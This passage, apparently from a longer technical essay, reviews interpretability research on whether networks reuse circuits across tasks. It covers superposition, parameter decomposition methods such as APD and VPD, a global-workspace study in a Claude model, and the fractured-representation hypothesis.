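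In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They trained the networks on Boolean functions, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into an output of 0 or 1. Each explanation specified which part of the network computed the function and which logic gates that part implemented. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

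The same circuit can have more than one interpretation because the meaning of a unit's activity is partly a matter of convention. Suppose a unit is active only when both of its inputs are 1. If researchers read activity as 1, the unit computes AND. If they read activity as 0, it computes NAND, and both descriptions give the right output as long as the reading of the next layer is changed to match.

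Overlap figures are less reliable when a task has more than one adequate circuit. Suppose a network has two adders, and either is enough for one task, while another task always uses the left-hand adder. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit might choose either adder for the flexible task, so the measured overlap between the tasks could be complete or zero for the same network. Ablation can also miss a component that has a backup. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites the original study of the names task in GPT-2 Small, which found heads that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

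A researcher who could list every adequate circuit could check whether they all include the same component. If the left-hand adder were in every circuit for both tasks, the finding that it is reused would not depend on the method. Listing every circuit is feasible in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks but not in a whole language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* takes a more limited approach, testing every subset of particular groups of neurons in pre-trained models from three families. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers make when analysing a circuit, and according to its subtitle, the evidence does not survive reasonable variation.

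The same paper cites a study in which changing the input statistics, but not the task, led to structurally different circuits that implemented the same computation. Low overlap between two tasks' circuits is therefore also weak evidence that the tasks have nothing in common.

### Combining circuits

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by running one task's circuit on another task. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides the resulting score by the score of the target task's own circuit. If the other task's circuit scores 0.6 and the target task's own circuit scores 0.8, the ratio is 0.75. The ratio can be misleadingly large when the target task's own circuit scores very low.

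Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used this kind of test on a transformer with 58 million parameters. They trained it only to edit strings of symbols, using ten operations. For example, "copy" leaves the string unchanged, "echo" repeats its last symbol, "repeat" writes the whole string twice, and "reverse" writes it backwards.

To find the circuit for an operation, they trained a mask over the network's activations, much as Csordás and colleagues did for weights. They replaced each activation the mask removed with its average value. They also tested the method on small transformers compiled from known programs, and it recovered every neuron in the correct circuits.

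Most pairs of circuits overlapped by 0.20 to 0.30. The circuits for reverse, swap (which exchanges the first and last symbols) and shift (which moves the first symbol to the end) overlapped more, by 0.36 to 0.42. Chance could explain part of this overlap. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.24. Two random sets that each had 20% of the activations would overlap by 0.11.

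In the more informative cross-task tests, the repeat circuit performed "copy" with 90% accuracy, and the echo and swap circuits also did well on it, but the copy circuit could not perform repeat, echo or swap. The copy circuit was the smallest and lay mostly inside the others. We would expect this if the other operations reuse copying and add something to it, as a short program would.

Two circuits can look more alike than they are if their tasks require the same answer for some symbols. On the swap task, the copy circuit scored 0.64 for matching the full network across the whole string, because swapping leaves the middle of a string unchanged. It scored 0.01 on the symbols for which copying and swapping require different answers.

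Mondorf and colleagues then combined pairs of circuits by keeping every activation in either circuit. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform "echo" alone, but the combined circuit did so with 78% accuracy. The combined swap and reverse circuits reached 33% on "shift". Mondorf and colleagues take these results to suggest some modularity.

That modularity has limits. Combining the swap and reverse circuits reduced accuracy on "reverse" from 96% to 45%, whereas adding a routine to a modular program shouldn't interfere with existing ones. A combined circuit also restores more of the original network, which could already perform "echo". Adding an equally large random set of activations to the repeat circuit would show how much of the gain on "echo" comes from restoring activations of any kind.

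### One swap across many tasks

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tested sharing in larger models by changing one piece of information and checking the effect on several tasks. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which many specialised processes in the brain read from a shared workspace.

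The Jacobian lens associates each word in the model's vocabulary with a direction in the residual stream. To find the direction for "France" at some layer, the method estimates how small changes in the residual stream there affect the model's tendency to produce "France", immediately or later in the text, and averages these effects over 1,000 prompts. The direction therefore represents the model's general tendency to produce the word, whereas an attribution graph describes one prompt.

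They then took prompts about France and exchanged the activity along the "France" and "China" directions, leaving the rest of the residual stream unchanged. The same exchange made the model give China's capital, main language and continent. They repeated the test with countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category. The expected answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the exchange raised this to 101 trials, or 53%.

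Exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They tended to fail when the original word's direction was only weakly active, so the model may represent some concepts in a form that the lens can't detect. But one edit changed the answers to several kinds of question consistently, which measuring overlap alone cannot show.

The representation is also shared between languages. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" became active. Replacing these with the directions for "long" and "longer" changed the model's Chinese answer from the word for "big" to the word for "long". Gurnee and colleagues note that this agrees with earlier evidence that multilingual models do some of their computation in a representation close to English.

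The workspace is a small part of the residual stream. Typically about 25 word directions are active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in activity. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues divided the representation of each item into a part inside the workspace and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part for that of another item brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

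This is evidence of a shared format more than a shared module. The direction for "France" is like an argument that many functions accept in the same form. A shared format is one part of an interface, but the processes that use it could still be thoroughly entangled with one another. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that the processing outside the workspace consists of encapsulated modules.

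Information can also bypass the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while it read the question. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the passage. Editing only the workspace would therefore change the model's answers about the language without changing the language it writes in.

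Removing the ten most active word directions at each position, apart from those for likely next words, also affected some tasks much more than others. Removing them over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions almost to zero, but hardly changed performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging a text's sentiment. A policy for many tasks can therefore have a shared workspace that some of its tasks don't need.

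### Plans and facts in the workspace

The workspace can also hold plans. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "night". At the start of the second line, the direction for "fight" was already active, and the model ended the line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the planned ending influenced how the model reached it.

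The same format holds intermediate results in other tasks. To state how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the model must first work out that the animal is a spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in this intermediate result changed the answer from eight to six. In another task, the model had to repeat or change an earlier choice depending on whether the result had made it happy or sad. Swapping the directions for these two strategies reversed its decision.

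These experiments show that intermediate results for different tasks are stored in a similar form, but not that the same components produce them. The components that choose a rhyme might be entirely separate from the ones that choose between repeating and changing. Testing this would require disabling the planning components for one task while the model performs the other, as in the test proposed for Sokoban and Boxworld.

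The evidence for a reused world model has a similar gap. The direction for "France" resembles the pointers that Wentworth expects goals to contain, since the model uses it to find facts about the same country when answering several questions. But the model could store those facts in different places. If a country moved its capital, an engineer might have to correct one set of weights for questions about capitals and another for questions about where the government is based. None of these studies of circuits and the workspace tested across tasks how a model predicts an environment's response to actions, which is different from knowing facts about countries.

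## Many circuits in one set of weights: superposition and attempts to separate them

A network can pack many unrelated circuits into the same neurons, so that each neuron works in several tasks even if no two of the tasks have anything in common. When researchers find a neuron that works in two tasks, they often suspect that the tasks share a step, but the neuron may instead be part of two unrelated circuits.

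### More features than neurons

A network typically represents a feature, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, at most 1,000 directions can be at right angles to one another. If every feature has its own direction at right angles to the rest, reading one feature never picks up any of the others. In superposition, the directions are only nearly at right angles, so the layer can represent many more features than it has neurons.

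Superposition makes the reading of each feature noisy. With 1,000 neurons and randomly chosen directions, an active feature typically adds about 3% of its strength to the reading of any other. Ten active features add about 10%, because their contributions partly cancel, but 500 would add about 70%. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-known toy model as a test case. The model compresses its inputs into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If most inputs are zero most of the time, the model can learn to place five features in two dimensions, arranged as the corners of a pentagon. A negative b then pushes small errors below zero, and the ReLU removes them.

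### Fitting many circuits into one network

Computing with features in superposition is harder than storing them. In *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Lucius Bushnaq and Jake Mendel proposed a way to pack many small networks into one large one. Their calculation was wrong for networks with several layers, where the noise grew too fast. A follow-up, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, corrected the construction.

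Suppose there are T small circuits, each d neurons wide, and a large network D neurons wide. The circuits have more neurons in total than the network, so they must share. The construction copies every circuit neuron onto several network neurons, say five, and the next layer averages the copies to recover its value. Any two neurons from different circuits share at most one network neuron, so a neuron in another circuit can disturb at most one of the five copies. Each circuit's weights are spread over the network neurons that hold its copies, and the large network's weights are the sum of these spread-out weights over all the circuits.

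At first, the active circuits spill a little activity into inactive circuits that share their neurons. The inactive circuits' weights are still in the network, so in the next layer they process this activity and pass it back to the active circuits as noise. There are so many inactive circuits that this second effect would soon drown the signal. The construction therefore assumes that a small disturbance leaves an inactive circuit switched off. Noise can then pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. With z circuits active, the typical error from the second layer onwards is about

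√((l − 1)zTd²/D²)

times the signal, where l is the number of the layer.

For example, suppose a network with 10,000 neurons per layer holds 3,000 circuits, each ten neurons wide, with three active at a time. Together, the circuits have 30,000 neurons per layer, three times as many as the network. The formula gives an error of about 9% of the signal in the second layer and 28% in the tenth, but it omits a constant factor.

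The worst errors also have to stay smaller than the signal. This limits the number of circuits to roughly

T ≈ D²/(z²d²),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the network's width makes room for four times as many circuits, whereas doubling the number active at once cuts the room to a quarter. By contrast, the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with its width.

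For the example, the formula gives about 111,000 circuits, but it ignores factors that matter a great deal. *Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction with hand-coded weights, and a comment on that post reports that the construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. That would allow 4,000 circuits in the example. Under this limit, superposition helps only if the network is more than 250 times as wide as each circuit, because a narrower network could hold as many circuits by giving each its own neurons.

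### Shared neurons without shared information

In the example, each network neuron carries parts of about 15 circuits. Disabling one neuron therefore disturbs about 15 tasks, so it meets the definition of reuse. But the circuits' weights could all be random and independent, and then one circuit's behaviour would give no information about another's. Scrambling two unrelated maps by exclusive-or also produced reuse without shared information.

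Superposition doesn't shorten the network's description either, although it reduces the number of neurons needed. If the circuits' weights are random and take eight bits each, the 3,000 circuits contain 2.4 million bits per layer, and a network that reproduces them exactly has to contain at least as many. The guarantee that a compact policy's behaviours share information doesn't apply, because the policy's description is as long as the separate descriptions of its circuits combined.

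Weights are shared much less than neurons in this construction. Each layer of the circuits has 300,000 weights, and each weight goes into 25 places, so they fill at most 7.5% of the large network's 100 million. Linda Linsefors, who co-wrote *Circuits in Superposition 2*, expects trained networks to keep circuits sparse in a similar way, because any connection that lets a signal through also lets noise through. In her preliminary experiments, small networks connected each circuit to few neurons when she added noise to their inputs, but not otherwise.

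In *Superposition of many models into one*, Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019) stored a large number of models in a single set of weights and retrieved each one separately. They could train one model for thousands of steps without much damage to the others. According to its subtitle, *Compressed Computation* (2025) finds dense circuits in a toy model that computes AND for pairs of inputs.

Computing the AND of every pair of inputs is an interesting task because its many parts share information. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that one layer can do this for m inputs, with a small error, using about m^(2/3) neurons times some logarithmic factors. For 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 ANDs, and m^(2/3) is 100 before constant and logarithmic factors.

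One way to do this is to connect each neuron to a random tenth of the inputs and have it fire when at least two of those inputs are on. The next layer computes whether inputs A and B are both on by averaging the neurons connected to both. If A and C are on instead, only about a tenth of those neurons fire. A single sentence describes all 499,500 tasks, but the network has no separate part for any one of them and no shared AND routine.

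Computing an arbitrary selection of ANDs takes a larger network, because the weights have to record the selected pairs. Specifying 1,000 of the 499,500 pairs takes about 10,400 bits. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a network that computes m′ arbitrary ANDs with about √m′ log m′ neurons, and proves that this is close to the minimum.

### Whether training produces it

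Researchers designed the circuit-packing and pairwise-AND constructions by hand, but it has been hard to show that training produces anything similar. Braun and colleagues trained a small network to compute more ReLU functions than it had neurons, which looked like computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) disputes that interpretation.

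The measure of error may explain the problem. Suppose a network has 100 outputs. Getting one of them wrong by 1 gives the same sum of squared errors as getting all of them wrong by 0.1, so training on squared error doesn't favor many small errors over a few large ones. With fourth powers, the single large error gives a sum 100 times as large as the many small ones. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained the same toy model on fourth-power error. In the trained network, each feature has a code, a small set of neurons that switch on for it, much as in the hand-built construction.

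This evidence comes from very small networks and depends on an unusual choice of loss. It makes superposed circuits plausible in larger networks but does not show how common they are.

### Taking the weights apart

If a network's weights are the sum of many circuits' weights, it may be possible to recover the separate terms. Braun and colleagues call this parameter decomposition. They treat all the weights as one long vector and look for components, vectors of the same length, that add up to it. They expect a single component to hold a fact such as "the sky is blue", even if the fact involves neurons scattered over several layers. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

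There are endless ways to write a vector as a sum, so the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), looks for the one that gives the shortest description of the components used on each input. It minimises three quantities:

- the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights
- the change in output when the network runs on only the few components that seem most important for an input
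- the complexity of those components, measured by how many directions and layers they involve.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models with known parts: the model that squeezes features through a small layer, the one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and a version of the second whose functions span several layers. APD recovered the known parts in all three, with small errors. However, each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and researchers had to specify in advance how many components an input should use.

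*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces APD's components with much smaller pieces. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix and has rank one, so it reads a single number from the layer's activity and writes it along a single direction. A second network predicts how important each piece is for each input, from 0 to 1. Training removes random amounts of the unimportant pieces and penalises any change in the output. The method recovered the known parts of APD's toy models and of two harder ones on which APD had failed.

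### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The next version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), is the first to decompose a whole language model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. VPD minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random removal | Changes in output when random amounts of the unimportant pieces are missing |
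| Adversarial removal | Changes in output when an optimiser chooses the most damaging amounts to remove |
| Importance | Using many pieces on one input |
| Frequency | Using the same piece on very many inputs |
| Remainder | Any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights |

The two removal terms keep the method from building a kind of lookup table. Without them, it could create a separate piece for every training example, each reproducing the right output on its own example but unrelated to how the network works. Such pieces would interfere with one another if some of the "unimportant" ones stayed switched on.

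The frequency term deals with superposition. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a construction with 64 circuits in layers of 21 neurons, where the circuits come in groups of eight that share a source or target neuron. The sum of a group's eight pieces still has rank one, so a method that only counted pieces would leave them merged, even though each belongs to a different circuit.

VPD ended up using about 10,000 pieces, of which 205 on average mattered for any one token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different pieces present. The last column gives the point in training when the original model predicted equally well.

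| Pieces present | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces and random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important pieces only | 2.94 | 12% |

So a few hundred pieces reproduce much of what the model does on a token, but they lose most of what it learned later in training.

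The decomposition reduces what a researcher has to examine for one token to between 1% and 3% of the weights it replaces, but it doesn't make the whole model any shorter. Depending on the matrix, a piece takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 pieces take 15 to 38 million, compared with 28 million in the original weights. The amount to examine per token differs from the length of the shortest program, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe even the per-token amount as a proxy. They would prefer to minimise the description of the computation itself, but have no general measure of how simple a computation is.

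Some pieces appear to be reused throughout the model's work. The query and key matrices determine where attention goes, and in the second layer, one piece in each matrix works with the other to direct attention to recent tokens. Both pieces are active on more than 96% of tokens. Removing the query piece reduced attention to recent tokens in a way that removing other pieces did not. Because the two pieces are spread over several attention heads, a study that took heads as its units would have divided this operation among them.

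Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They changed the direction that one piece writes to, which made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers had picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated pieces.

The most serious failure is that removing pieces that are supposed not to matter can badly damage the model's predictions. When an optimiser had 20 steps to choose which of these pieces to remove, the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's was 0.83. With 320 steps, it was 40. Assigning every token equal probability would give a divergence below 11, so the damaged model was confidently wrong.

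However, superposition makes perfect robustness too much to ask. Suppose 1,000 inactive circuits each add noise of 0.001, about half of them positive and half negative. The noise almost cancels, leaving a total of about 0.03. An optimiser that removes only the negative half raises the total to about 0.5, even though the division into circuits is correct. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness to require, but they think their decomposition could be much more robust.

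### Two networks that draw the same picture

Parameter decomposition assumes that a network has parts to find. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often produces poorly organised parts. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, networks trained for a specific objective tend to split information that belongs together into disconnected, redundant pieces. These pieces become entangled with others, so behaviours that should be independent affect each other. The two adders that Csordás and colleagues found for one operation would be a mild case of fracture.

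Their experiment uses networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so a researcher can display any hidden neuron's activity as a picture over the whole canvas. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

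The bred and trained networks produced nearly identical pictures, but the neurons of the bred networks showed orderly patterns, such as a symmetrical outline, whereas those of the trained networks showed irregular patches. Changing one weight in the network bred to draw a skull could open the skull's mouth and leave the rest of the face intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had little to do with the parts of a face. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this as a gap between observation and intervention, since two networks, like the two direction-givers in the town, can give the same outputs and still respond differently to a change inside them.

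The bred and trained networks differ in the variety of their goals as well as in how they were produced. The bred networks had a long history in which visitors kept choosing new targets, while each trained network had only one picture to copy. If a network is never trained on the skull with its mouth open, little in its training favors keeping the mouth separate. The difference may therefore come more from the variety of goals, as in Kashtan and Alon's circuits, than from gradient descent. Driscoll and colleagues' networks, trained by gradient descent on 15 tasks, did reuse a common ring of fixed points. The hypothesis is better supported for networks with one narrow objective than for a policy with many tasks.

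Fracture and entanglement are also different from superposition. In the hand-built network, 15 circuits share a neuron but hardly affect one another, because the construction suppresses the noise. Its circuits are separate pieces in weight space, though not separate sets of neurons.

### Whether the parts belong to the network

Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, so VPD would produce pieces with a narrow interface even from random weights. It could be a discovery about the model, however, that so few pieces are enough for each token and that the same ones keep recurring.

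The number of pieces VPD uses seems to depend more on the model than on how many pieces the researchers make available. Bushnaq and colleagues reran VPD with between half and four times as many pieces available as in their main run. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000, by a stricter count than the one that gave 10,000. Transcoders, an alternative method that trains a simpler substitute for each layer, used nearly all the pieces available.

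The pieces are less stable than their number. Between VPD runs with different random seeds, a piece and its best match had an average similarity of only 0.28. Identical pieces would score 1, and untrained pieces score 0.01. The directions that pieces read and write, compared separately, scored about 0.5, while the directions in transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.6 to 0.8. So VPD finds a stable number of pieces but different ones each time, while transcoders find more stable pieces but as many as the researcher allows. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that there may be a space of equally good decompositions. The three exclusive-or strings are a simple example of this, since no pair of them was more correct than the others.

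Bushnaq and colleagues join pieces from different matrices into larger components by minimising a description length. This requires another choice, the setting α, which determines how much the size of each component counts compared with the number of components. For two equally common pieces out of 10,000, their formula joins them at α = 1 if they are needed together more than about 13% of the time. The threshold rises to 60% at α = 10 and 90% at α = 60. The same network could therefore be described as having "one planner" or "a planner and three helpers", depending on α.

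There is better evidence that a piece is part of the network itself if it keeps appearing when these choices change. Researchers could decompose one model many times, with different seeds and values of α, and use each decomposition to predict how a given edit would affect each of the model's tasks. If the predictions agreed and were right, differences between the pieces would matter little. If only some predictions agreed, those would identify the parts of the model that its weights determine, and the remaining pieces would be a convenient way of describing it.
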